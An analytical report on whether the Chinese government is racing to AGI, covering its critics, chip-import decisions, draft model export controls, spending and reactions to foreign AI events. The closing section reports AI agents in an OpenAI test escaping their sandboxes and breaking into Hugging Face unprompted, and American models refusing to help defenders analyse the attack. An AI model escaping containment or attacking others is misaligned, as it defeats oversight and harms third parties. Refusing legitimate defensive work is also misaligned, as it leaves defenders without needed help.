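Zhu Songchun takes the hardest line against large language models. He left the University of California, Los Angeles, and now directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which he founded with state backing in 2020. According to CSET, BIGAI recruited some 30 scientists who had trained at leading American and British universities, and chose not to build very large language models. Zhu calls the usual approach "big data, small task", because developers train a model on trillions of words to do one thing, predict the next word. He wants "small data, big task", in which an agent learns many skills from little experience. He compares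 the achievements of Chinese language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

Zhu's definition of AGI is also stricter than the founders'. A general system must handle tasks that nobody specified in advance, set tasks for itself and act on its own values. Hannas and colleagues point out that the last requirement is politically attractive. The Party can't easily censor a model whose workings are opaque, so a system with approved values built in would suit it well. Nobody has shown that such values would hold in a highly capable system.

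The CSET brief establishes that these doubts are common among prominent scientists. It is less convincing on how far China has turned to other methods. Most of the scientists say that language models are not enough by themselves, which is a much weaker claim than Zhu's. The team's search found 63 relevant research papers, and a specialist picked 24 of them as examples. Several of these are about better prompting or fine-tuning, which improve language models rather than replace them. Many of the critics also run laboratories that would gain if the state funded alternatives, just as the founders gain from enthusiasm about language models.

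### The critics and the models of 2026

Since CSET published the brief in January 2025, models have become much better at mathematics and programming, which weakens the objection that this kind of system cannot reason. Zhu was still critical in a later interview with the state broadcaster CGTN, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. He said that most people in companies who talk about AGI have done no deep research on it and use the word to raise funds. He was criticizing their motives rather than assessing what their newest models can do.

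Zhu presented his agent, Tong Tong, as the first real AGI agent. She is a simulated child who began in one small room with toys on a table. Her makers then gave her an apartment, a family and a kindergarten, and later a town where she has to find out who is responsible for a stray cat. This is an interesting way to study how skills build on one another, but a simulated town is far simpler than a real one, so success there is weak evidence that the method will overtake language models.

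The objection about learning has held up best, and the founders largely accept it. Liang says that today's agents are limited because they cannot keep learning. Zhang Peng notes that many researchers expect something else to replace the transformer, the design behind current language models. The founders and their critics still disagree about what should come first. Zhu and Tang think an AI has to interact with the world to become general. Liang thinks that starting with robots would be slow and exhausting, and that a system that can already learn and do research will make them easier to build. A government that wants AGI should concentrate on computing power if Liang is right, but if the critics are right, China's spending on robots is also spending on AGI, even if its planners don't describe it that way.

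### Channels to the leadership

Scientists who brief Xi or lecture to the Politburo, as Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning have done, have the most direct access. In a February 2025 article, Gao described AI as in transition from weak to strong and called it a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". He was telling very senior readers that much more capable systems were coming, though the word "transition" gives no date. The AI+ directive followed Zheng's lecture in April, but the premier had already announced the AI+ initiative in 2024, so neither scientist can take credit for it.

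Premier Li Qiang also holds symposia at which outsiders comment on government policy. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity, says Liang attended one in January 2025 alongside much older academics, officials and heads of state companies. The participants reportedly discussed a draft of the annual government work report. The final version Li delivered promoted AI+, the wide application of large models, and phones and computers with AI built in. ChinaTalk's Skeptic concludes that if Liang argued for AGI, he was unsuccessful.

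Contact with ministries is more routine. H says that each ministry regularly asks companies in its sector for their views, which he regards as normal consultation, and that any leading company can contact the ministries under the State Council directly. The state also uses its contacts to control companies. According to H, DeepSeek needs approval from Hangzhou's propaganda officials for its public communications. The 2017 plan also called for an expert committee to advise on AI strategy, but such bodies seldom publish their advice, so outsiders cannot compare it with the government's decisions.

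State-backed scientists have probably had more effect on policy than founders. In March 2024, Wu Zhaohui, then a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called for exploring general AI by multiple routes, including embodied AI and swarm intelligence. Two years later, the Five-Year Plan named both alongside its clause on AGI. Its task on brain-inspired intelligence is also close to what the critics of language models want. But some of this vocabulary goes back to the 2017 plan, so Wu may have been repeating official language as much as shaping it. Beijing's Haidian district, home to more than 90 developers of large models, issued its own three-year plan for embodied AI in April 2024.

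Zhu asked for more than this, telling high-level state bodies that AGI was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons and a satellite. The state funded his institute, but in early 2025 ChinaTalk found no national effort to pool resources for AGI. Officials seem to have treated his approach as one of several worth backing.

State investment has brought the companies closer to the government without committing the government to their goal of building AGI. In January 2025, the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of finance for AI over five years. Zhipu's Zhang Peng co-chaired the launch with the bank's chairman and others, and state-led funds invested in Zhipu that March. The bank's finance is for the whole AI industry, including chips and data, and for AI in robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials.

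Liang told his investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", but that may be changing. HK01's *梁文鋒揚言不希望DeepSeek成下一間騰訊式企業 冀能實現AGI* relays a Bloomberg report from July 2026 that Beijing has begun to see DeepSeek and similar companies as national assets to nurture, protect and eventually export, as it once saw steel mills and shipyards. But China built up those industries for growth and exports, and it could want cheap AI to sell abroad without expecting AGI.

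### Does Xi share the founders' aim?

Liang also met Xi, at a gathering with entrepreneurs in February 2025. ChinaTalk's Believer treats the meeting as serious state recognition of a man whose stated goal is AGI. The invitation did recognize Liang, but it is very weak evidence of what Xi believes, because Xi would probably have invited him even if he thought AGI was decades away. Liang was the founder of the most talked-about company in China, and the government wanted to reassure private business after years of tough regulation. The best seats went to companies best known for hardware, such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. The Believer points out that Huawei designs China's AI chips, but chips serve nearly every goal the leadership has.

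Top leaders' favour does not always last, either. In 2013, Premier Li Keqiang invited Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, to exclusive symposia and praised his company for creating jobs. The state later targeted Alibaba in its crackdown on internet companies.

A better test is whether Beijing gives Liang the chips he says he lacks. By the leaked account, DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of it newly arrived. To train a model as large as the biggest existing ones, he would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's. If Xi shared his aim and thought it urgent, the government could order state companies and local data centres to hand over some of their chips. There was no sign of such an order by summer 2026, when Liang was still telling investors he would buy as many chips as he could get at a reasonable price.

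## Is the Chinese government racing to AGI?

Analysts disagree about whether the Chinese government is racing to AGI, partly because they mean different things by "racing". Racing to AGI means prioritizing getting there before a rival over other goals, such as safety, low cost or self-reliance. A government can fund AGI research and hope it succeeds without racing in this sense, as many governments do with nuclear fusion.

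### The case for a race

In an October 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, Johnson calls AGI a "top-priority project" of the Party's technology planning and traces it through official acts. In 2018, Xi urged scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI. Local governments later held AGI contests, which drew more than 120 companies in Inner Mongolia and more than 300 teams in Anhui. Anhui offered subsidies to winning projects that settled in the province. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025, Shanghai launched a programme with five branches of AGI, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. That same month, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI.

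Johnson also argues that Beijing wants both practical tools and AGI, and that the two support each other. Applications bring growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives China capabilities that no foreign state can withhold. If this is right, the AI+ initiative and the use of AI in factories and hospitals do not prove that Beijing only wants practical tools, as some people claim they do.

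This is a fair point, but it lets almost any AI policy count as AGI policy. Johnson counts the AI+ directive, for instance, although Chan points out that it does not directly mention AGI. And if AGI and diffusion support each other, Beijing has not had to sacrifice much for AGI. China could therefore have the ambition Johnson describes without racing to AGI.

Researchers at CSET rely more on what laboratories do. In July 2023, they published a study of Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most of the papers covered routine applications, but the researchers found a significant body of work on technologies that could lead to AGI, and concluded that China's claims to be working towards it were genuine.

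*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a state-backed attempt to reach AGI by having AI deal with a whole city's affairs. According to the brief, the developers hope the AI will become more general as it learns from this work. In 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a "general AI platform" to supply the city's industries. In 2022, Peking University opened an institute in the same zone, with Zhu Songchun of BIGAI as its chief scientist. The institute's main project is a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people that combines data on individuals, groups and public services. Its developers say officials could use it to test policies and get early warning of social problems. Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the scheme to other cities if it works, since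 China often tries national projects in one place first.

The Wuhan project matters to the dispute because it would need far fewer chips than an American laboratory uses. If China reached AGI this way, analysts who compare the two countries' chips and budgets would have missed its progress.

But the brief offers little evidence of the government's intentions. Hannas and colleagues write that the national government shares DeepSeek's goal of AGI, citing DeepSeek's profile on a model-sharing website and CSET's own 2023 study. The computing power involved is also modest. Wuhan's AI Computing Center, which hosts the Institute of Automation's main model, had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. Nvidia rates one of its H200 chips at about 1 petaflop for the arithmetic used in training, so the centre had roughly the power of 400 such chips, if its operators count in the same way. The projected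 total for all of Wuhan in 2025 was 30 exaflops, or about 30,000 chips, spread over several centres that also serve gene research, aerospace and hundreds of companies. Beijing is clearly willing to support this route to AGI, but it would probably have provided more computing power if it were in a hurry.

### The case against

ChinaTalk sided with its Skeptic in early 2025, mainly because it found no concentrated national effort. An earlier state AI "megaproject" had spread about $300 million across dozens of small research projects. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismissed this as diplomatic talk meant to calm the Americans, and that may be right. Investors were also holding back. Alibaba and Tencent had put $341 million into Zhipu, while Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI.

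In a February 2026 essay, Chan explains why a government that takes AI very seriously might still not race. One reason is doubt among Chinese researchers about current methods. Another is a view in China that coming second would be only a small disadvantage. In January 2026, Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that Chinese teams can even outperform the pioneers in some areas, and gave electric cars as an example. If Beijing agrees, it has little reason to sacrifice other goals to be first. It could sincerely hold this view even though acting on it would be a disastrous mistake if a lead in AGI turned out to be permanent.

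In his testimony to Congress that April, Chan described China as running several other races, in efficient models, adoption and AI for the physical world. He also described a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make the whole semiconductor supply chain Chinese, which shows that Beijing can organize a crash programme when it wants one, and that it chose to do so for chips rather than AGI. The chip programme would make sense even if nobody had thought of AGI, because cars, missiles and phones all need chips, though Johnson's side can reply that AGI needs them too.

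The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* goes a step further and argues that American companies are the ones racing.

### Five indicators

Chan suggested judging whether Beijing is racing by how it treats imported chips, whether it centralizes computing power and whether it lets companies publish their models. The table also covers how Beijing treats researchers and start-ups, and how it uses money.

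| Indicator | What a state racing to AGI would do | What Beijing had done by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 chips | Import as many as Washington will license | Allowed limited purchases from July, case by case, and kept many of the chips out of the mainland |
| Computing power | Gather the best chips under one or two operators | Planned a national network for sharing capacity, and as of February had left companies' data centres alone |
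| Models | Keep the best models and methods secret | Drafted export controls on the most capable models, with automatic licences for open release |
| Researchers and start-ups | Keep them at home and on AGI work | Widened travel curbs to private firms' top AI staff, and reversed a foreign takeover |
| Money | Concentrate it on a few frontier laboratories | Spread it across the AI industry, chips, robotics and other technologies |

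### Nvidia's chips

The H200 chip is the best test of whether Beijing is racing to AGI, because for most of 2026 Beijing could choose whether to let it in. In January, the US Commerce Department began to consider licences for H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. By May it had approved 272,000 H200s and similar older chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, according to licensing data described in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford). A government racing to AGI would have let the chips in at once, but Beijing did not.

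Beijing waited until July to tell companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some Nvidia H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were negligible in mid-July. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent went ahead in August.

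By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters figures cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

The larger figure, 600,000 chips, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and it had shipped very few before then. That would be $4,000 per chip, whereas a Chinese university paid a reseller about $61,000 per chip in October. Even at half the reseller's price, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 80,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have booked much of the Hong Kong stock as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

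Beijing was also giving up less computing power than the Hong Kong stock suggests. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent each had a US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Companies can train models in data centres abroad, so the arrangement protected Huawei's home market without depriving them of all those chips. It still made their work slower and more awkward, and a government that wanted AGI above all would have accepted the damage to Huawei instead.

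H200 imports will be a poorer test of Beijing's intentions from now on, because if Chinese companies receive few Nvidia chips, that may not be Beijing's decision. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The day before, the Trump administration had moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to rent capacity to Chinese companies.

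### Scattered computing power

Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, has described China's planned "nationwide integrated compute network" as a long-term project to make better use of existing capacity, Chan writes. The plan sounds like the centralization a race would require, but in February 2026 Chan saw no sign that the state was taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent.

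Leaving chips scattered among companies slows large training runs. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), about five times the most used for any Chinese model released by October 2026. With 10,000 H200s running at 40% of their rated speed, a normal rate for large training runs, it would need nearly ten months. If five companies pooled 10,000 chips each at one site, they could do it in two months. The companies are rivals and would strongly object, so the government would probably have to order it.

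### Models and people kept at home

In February, Chan could cite China's open models as evidence against a race, because leading Chinese labs were publishing the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of their strongest models with Beijing's encouragement. This indicator has changed the most since then.

By early July, the commerce ministry had spent a month meeting with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, and treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. They also discussed restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

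On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to transfer the core technology of a large model abroad if the model met any one of three conditions, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out:

- Its developers used at least 10^26 floating-point operations to train it. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest released Chinese models used about 2 × 10^25.
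- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Four Chinese models passed this mark, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures, which include overall performance, usage and safety.

The core technology includes source code, architecture and training methods as well as weights. China would ban six AI technologies from export outright, including models trained on the state's most sensitive data and agents built for defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

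The draft leaves companies considerable freedom. In a published Q&A, the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for companies that release AI technology as open source, and said the controls would not cover anything already public. Foreigners could also keep using a controlled model through an app or a paid online connection. The controls would most affect companies that want to sell or license core technology privately, or to come under foreign ownership. In mid-November the controls were still a draft, although exporters had been required to register since 16 October, as the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*.

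The rules could still become a serious barrier. Officials who receive every application can start refusing some, and the 2-trillion-parameter threshold will soon cover more models. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

Beijing has reasons to keep its best models secret besides any race to AGI, though a state in such a race would be expected to do the same. Chinese authorities worry that Washington could use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws, against China, and they may not want rivals or criminals to have a Chinese equivalent. In The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment says China will have to face the fact that some models will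 eventually become dangerous. In Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the commerce ministry's spokesperson similarly cited misuse by non-state actors and the need to keep AI under human control.

Trade is another motive. ChinaTalk notes that Beijing has used the same list in recent years for technologies for which the world depends on China, such as rare earth processing. The October draft also covers solar panels and gene therapy. China would have reason to protect its solar industry whatever it thought about AGI, and much of the same reasoning applies to AI models that foreign companies have started to rely on.

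The same explanations could account for Beijing's treatment of people and start-ups. In April 2026, the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Investigators also looked into whether Manus and other start-ups had broken export control laws by moving. By July, China had expanded travel curbs to "top AI talent at private firms", according to a headline in The Straits Times. Travel curbs would help a state keep its methods secret in a race, but they would be just as useful to a state that wanted to stop successful companies from leaving.

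### The money

The largest Chinese sum in this debate is the Bank of China's five-year AI financing programme, which comes to $28 billion a year for the whole industry. It includes loans, bonds, insurance and leasing, so borrowers will have to repay much of it. Alibaba's three-year plan comes to about $17.5 billion a year, not counting the increase the company has since promised.

Chan told Congress in April that the American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined total of about $650 billion in 2026. After their first-quarter results, the Financial Times put the total at about $725 billion. That is 26 times the Bank of China's annual sum, and it averages $181 billion per company, ten times Alibaba's planned yearly spending.

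These figures are not national totals. ByteDance, Tencent and China's state telecoms companies also invest heavily, and the American figure includes data centres that do ordinary cloud work. More importantly, the $725 billion is private money. It is evidence of what American companies expect from AI and can afford, but not direct evidence of the US government's intentions. Alibaba's smaller budget is likewise weak evidence of Xi's intentions.

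The Chinese state's own spending is more informative. If Beijing thought its labs were losing a vital race for lack of capital, it could pay for a large computing cluster itself. It has found large sums for other technologies, including $47 billion for the third round of its semiconductor fund and nearly three times as much for the venture capital fund that backs robotics. DeepSeek, by contrast, raised about $7 billion in 2026, much of it from its founder.

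### Intent or a shortage of chips?

ChinaTalk's Believer attributes the gap to US export controls, arguing that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if they could get the chips. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them over many small sites where a lot of them stood idle. The Skeptic therefore sees a lack of belief in AGI as a better explanation than a lack of chips.

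The shortage probably explains most of the gap in spending. A company that cannot buy Nvidia's newest products has less to spend its money on, and Chinese chipmakers cannot yet make up the shortfall. They lack the most advanced lithography machines, so they make AI chips with older ones, which takes extra steps, ruins more of the chips and raises the cost of the rest. Chan cites a Nikkei report that they hope to increase annual output from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) to 100,000 within one or two years. He lists limited capital as a separate constraint, especially for start-ups, and this constraint would remain even if the US lifted every control.

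The chip shortage does not explain what China does with the chips it can get. In 2026, Beijing rationed H200s that Washington had already licensed because it preferred to protect demand for Chinese chips. Even 80,000 H200s, the low estimate, would be enough to train a 10^26-operation model in less than six weeks if gathered in one place. China would certainly have far more computing power without US controls, but Beijing has not used the chips it could still get as a government racing to AGI would.

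### Could Beijing be racing in secret?

Chan's first answer to this objection is that officials talk about AGI openly and let founders do the same, which would be odd if the goal were secret. This is not very convincing, because a government can allow public discussion of AGI while hiding its own programme, and having many companies talk about AGI makes such a programme easier to hide. His better argument is that a race requires visible actions.

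Electricity use is one of the hardest things to hide. The chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 H200s draw about 70 megawatts, and the largest American data centres are approaching a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. A site of that size needs substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But China builds so many data centres and factories that an analyst might see the site and not know what it was for.

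A secret programme would also be hard to hide because of the chips it would need. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. Liang says he would need 200,000 of them for a model of the largest size, which is more than a quarter of that output. If a secret programme took as many, the companies waiting for those chips would notice. Smaller purchases also come to light. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* describes how Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research and is on a US blacklist, bought two H200s for its management school. The reporters found the purchase in a procurement record on the university's website. A top-secret programme would be more careful, but it would also have many more chips to hide.

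The clearest sign of a secret government AGI project might be leading researchers leaving their jobs and no longer publishing. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and most of them publish papers, attend conferences or work for companies whose rivals watch them closely. If a hundred of the best disappeared from public work, their colleagues would talk about it, and anyone who counts papers, as CSET did, could notice the drop in publications.

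A secret attempt to out-build American laboratories would therefore be very hard to conceal for long, but a smaller programme would be much easier to hide. A few dozen researchers could test new methods on a few thousand chips inside an existing institute, and outsiders would have no reason to notice. The public evidence cannot rule out such a programme, which would matter a great deal if AGI depended on a new idea rather than on more computing power.

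### What changed in 2026

In early 2026, all three of Chan's indicators suggested that China was not racing to AGI. By November, Beijing had drafted controls on the country's best models, slightly loosened its limits on Nvidia chips, and tightened its hold on researchers and start-ups. It was still spreading its money widely, and there was no public sign that it had ordered companies to pool their chips.

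Some of these changes are better evidence of racing than others. States guard valuable technology for many reasons, so Beijing would probably have restricted models and travel in 2026 whether or not it was racing. Unlimited chip imports or seized data centres would be much stronger evidence, because Beijing would be hurting its own chipmakers or its most successful companies to move faster. The H200 decision in July was a small step in that direction. Beijing gave up a little self-reliance to help its laboratories train better models, but let the chips in so slowly that the help came late.

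The evidence up to November 2026 therefore favours those who doubt that the Chinese government is racing to AGI, though less strongly than it did in February. Johnson is right that the state supports AGI research and wants China to lead in AI, but Beijing has mostly chosen self-reliance when it conflicted with speed.

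## How have foreign events changed Beijing's view of AGI?

Beijing became more guarded about its AI models and researchers during 2026, while American systems were finding thousands of software flaws and, in one case, breaking into another company's servers. Chinese leaders may change their minds about AI when a foreign system does something new and impressive. If so, Beijing's interest in AGI would grow with the technology whatever the United States did. But they may instead respond mainly to American hostility, having learned from US export controls that AI is worth fighting over. In that case, chip controls could help cause the race that Washington wants to use them to win.

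### AlphaGo

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game played in China for more than two thousand years. In May 2017, it won all three games in eastern China against Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. The State Council issued its AI plan two months later. Many writers have called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that prompted a shocked United States to start a space programme.

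The match against Ke Jie came only two months before the plan, too late to have caused it. The match against Lee is a more likely cause, but the State Council had already made AI one of the 11 areas of its Internet Plus programme in July 2015, eight months before Lee lost. The Obama administration also published an AI strategy in October 2016, which gave Chinese planners a model and a competitor. AlphaGo probably expanded and hastened the plan rather than causing it. It also did little to promote AGI in particular, since a program that plays only Go is narrow AI, and AGI was a very minor item in the 2017 plan.

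### The first chip controls and ChatGPT

The Chinese government was pursuing self-reliance in chips before the United States imposed controls on AI chips, and set up a national chip fund in 2014. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the shock of 2018, when the Trump administration cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its American suppliers. Within weeks, Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for".

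On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, citing China's military modernization. Beijing complained to the World Trade Organization that December. In 2023, China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, and began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

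Washington closed a large gap in its chip export rules in October 2023. The original limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia could sell China versions with only that speed reduced. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that Washington replaced this test with one based on performance density, roughly computing power relative to chip size. Washington also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop buyers from passing chips on to China.

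OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the first chip rules, so the effects of the two have to be separated by the content of China's response rather than its timing. By the end of April 2023, Baidu, Alibaba, NetEase and SenseTime had launched similar services, Jiang and Feng reported, internet regulators had drafted rules for them, and the Politburo had endorsed the development of general AI. These steps make sense as a reply to ChatGPT but would not have been an obvious reply to a chip embargo. This is the clearest case of a foreign event changing how the leadership talked about AGI, although scientists such as Zhu Songchun had been arguing for general AI for years.

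ChatGPT gave officials a reason to want large models, and the American chip controls made those models harder to build. In the plans they wrote that spring, Beijing's city officials called the need for computing power "urgent" and intended to draw on spare capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Heide takes this as a clear sign that the controls were obstructing a new part of Chinese industrial policy.

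### DeepSeek

The Biden administration tightened the controls twice more before it left office. In December 2024 it put 140 Chinese companies on its export blacklist and restricted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, according to ETN's *USA asetti lisää kiinalaisyrityksiä mustalle listalle*. A day later, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. On 13 January 2025 the administration announced a rule that extended chip licensing to much of the world, with exemptions for certain allies and small orders. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes Nvidia calling the rule "unprecedented and misguided".

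DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model a week later. R1 performed almost as well as OpenAI's best public model at a much lower price, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on about 2,000 of the slowed-down chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Many people in both countries concluded that the controls had failed, although DeepSeek could buy those chips only because of a gap in the rules that Washington closed in 2023.

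By the end of February, Xi had met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and city governments and state companies were installing the company's models in their services. But officials had noticed Liang before the panic abroad. He attended Premier Li Qiang's symposium on 20 January, the day R1 came out and a week before Nvidia's shares fell. The foreign reaction turned him from a promising founder into a national symbol and probably sped up the use of DeepSeek's models in government offices, but the policy of spreading AI through the economy was already a year old.

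DeepSeek's success may also have changed what Beijing thought it could win. Kristy Loke, a researcher on China's AI governance, argues in the collection by Graylin and colleagues that it led Beijing and its advisers to put openness at the centre of their AI policy, because free and cheap Chinese models had gained users worldwide. She thinks that by choosing openness, Beijing implicitly rejected the idea that a lead of a few months at the frontier would be decisive. If so, DeepSeek's success abroad, the foreign event that most impressed Beijing in 2025, made a race to AGI look less necessary. Graylin, in the same collection, is more sceptical about the motive and reports that Chinese laboratories told him they publish their models mainly for commercial reasons. The export controls that the commerce ministry drafted in October 2026 also suggest that Beijing's commitment to openness has limits.

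### What Beijing did when the controls loosened

The Trump administration blocked exports of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing was also slow to allow imports of the more powerful H200 in 2026.

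Beijing's response to the relief is the best evidence that American hostility has had a lasting effect. Officials acted as though Washington could cut off the supply again at any time, and they were right. They would have welcomed the relief if they had simply wanted more chips. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin's Chinese contacts named export controls and blacklists as their main grievance with the United States, ahead of tariffs. They also treated the chip shortage as something they had learned to manage. Their companies trained frontier models largely on Nvidia hardware in other countries and spent a lot of engineering time adapting models to Huawei's chips.

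Beijing had also learned to use its own export controls. In October 2025 it announced broad restrictions on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the two governments agreed to a truce later that month. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain behind the truce: Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as China kept exporting critical minerals.

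### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), the model had found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and could chain several of them into an attack without expert help. Anthropic gave access only to about a dozen organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase but no Chinese companies, so that they could strengthen their defences.

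Chinese technology media mostly believed Anthropic's claims. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes the mood as "slightly-grudging esteem", even though some people in China call Claude the "anti-China AI". A writer for Founder Park, an outlet for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic collecting protection money from companies that shared its values. The same writer saw a more serious problem for laboratories that are behind, many of which improve their models by distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. If the strongest models are no longer on sale, these laboratories can't copy them and will find it hard even to learn what the models can do.

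Officials said much less at first. By May, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment saw signs that China was taking AI risks more seriously. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites his example of new guidance in which a key technical committee publicly and realistically assessed the weaknesses of Chinese models. The guidance appeared within about a month of the Mythos announcement, so the committee had probably begun work on it before the announcement.

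Stronger evidence of a reaction came in August, when unnamed people familiar with the matter said officials in Beijing feared Mythos could become an offensive weapon against China and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes (The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*). The officials were also reportedly drafting possible sanctions on American AI companies, to use if Washington punished Chinese ones.

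Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main intelligence agency, was the first senior official to discuss Mythos at length. In an article published on 13 September in the internet regulator's journal, he cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find software flaws and build malware. He warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure but did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen listed six kinds of risk, putting first the threat to political security from AI-written rumours and hostile propaganda. Chen also complained about foreign export controls and closed models.

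The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that a US official said the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. This evidence is second-hand and anonymous, but it fits the account from August. Mythos clearly worried Chinese officials, but it is much harder to tell whether their concern was what the model could do or who was allowed to use it.

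Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, doubts that Beijing's worry about shared dangers is sincere. He says the Chinese side showed little interest in such risks in an earlier round of talks, and that its "number-one priority is catching up to the United States in AI". But his evidence predates Mythos, and fear can be a reason for a government to want to catch up.

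### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Without human instruction, some escaped their sandboxes (closed test environments), reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, leading American models refused to process the details because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

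Chinese state media emphasized the Chinese model's role. People's Daily Online's *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* (2026), an article for Japanese readers, compared the attack with *The Terminator* and credited a Chinese AI with helping to bring the situation under control. Xinhua wrote that the model had "saved the day". The model probably did not do so, at least during the attack. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* finds that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 mostly to investigate afterwards, although the company's head of machine learning said the model had also helped to contain the attack.

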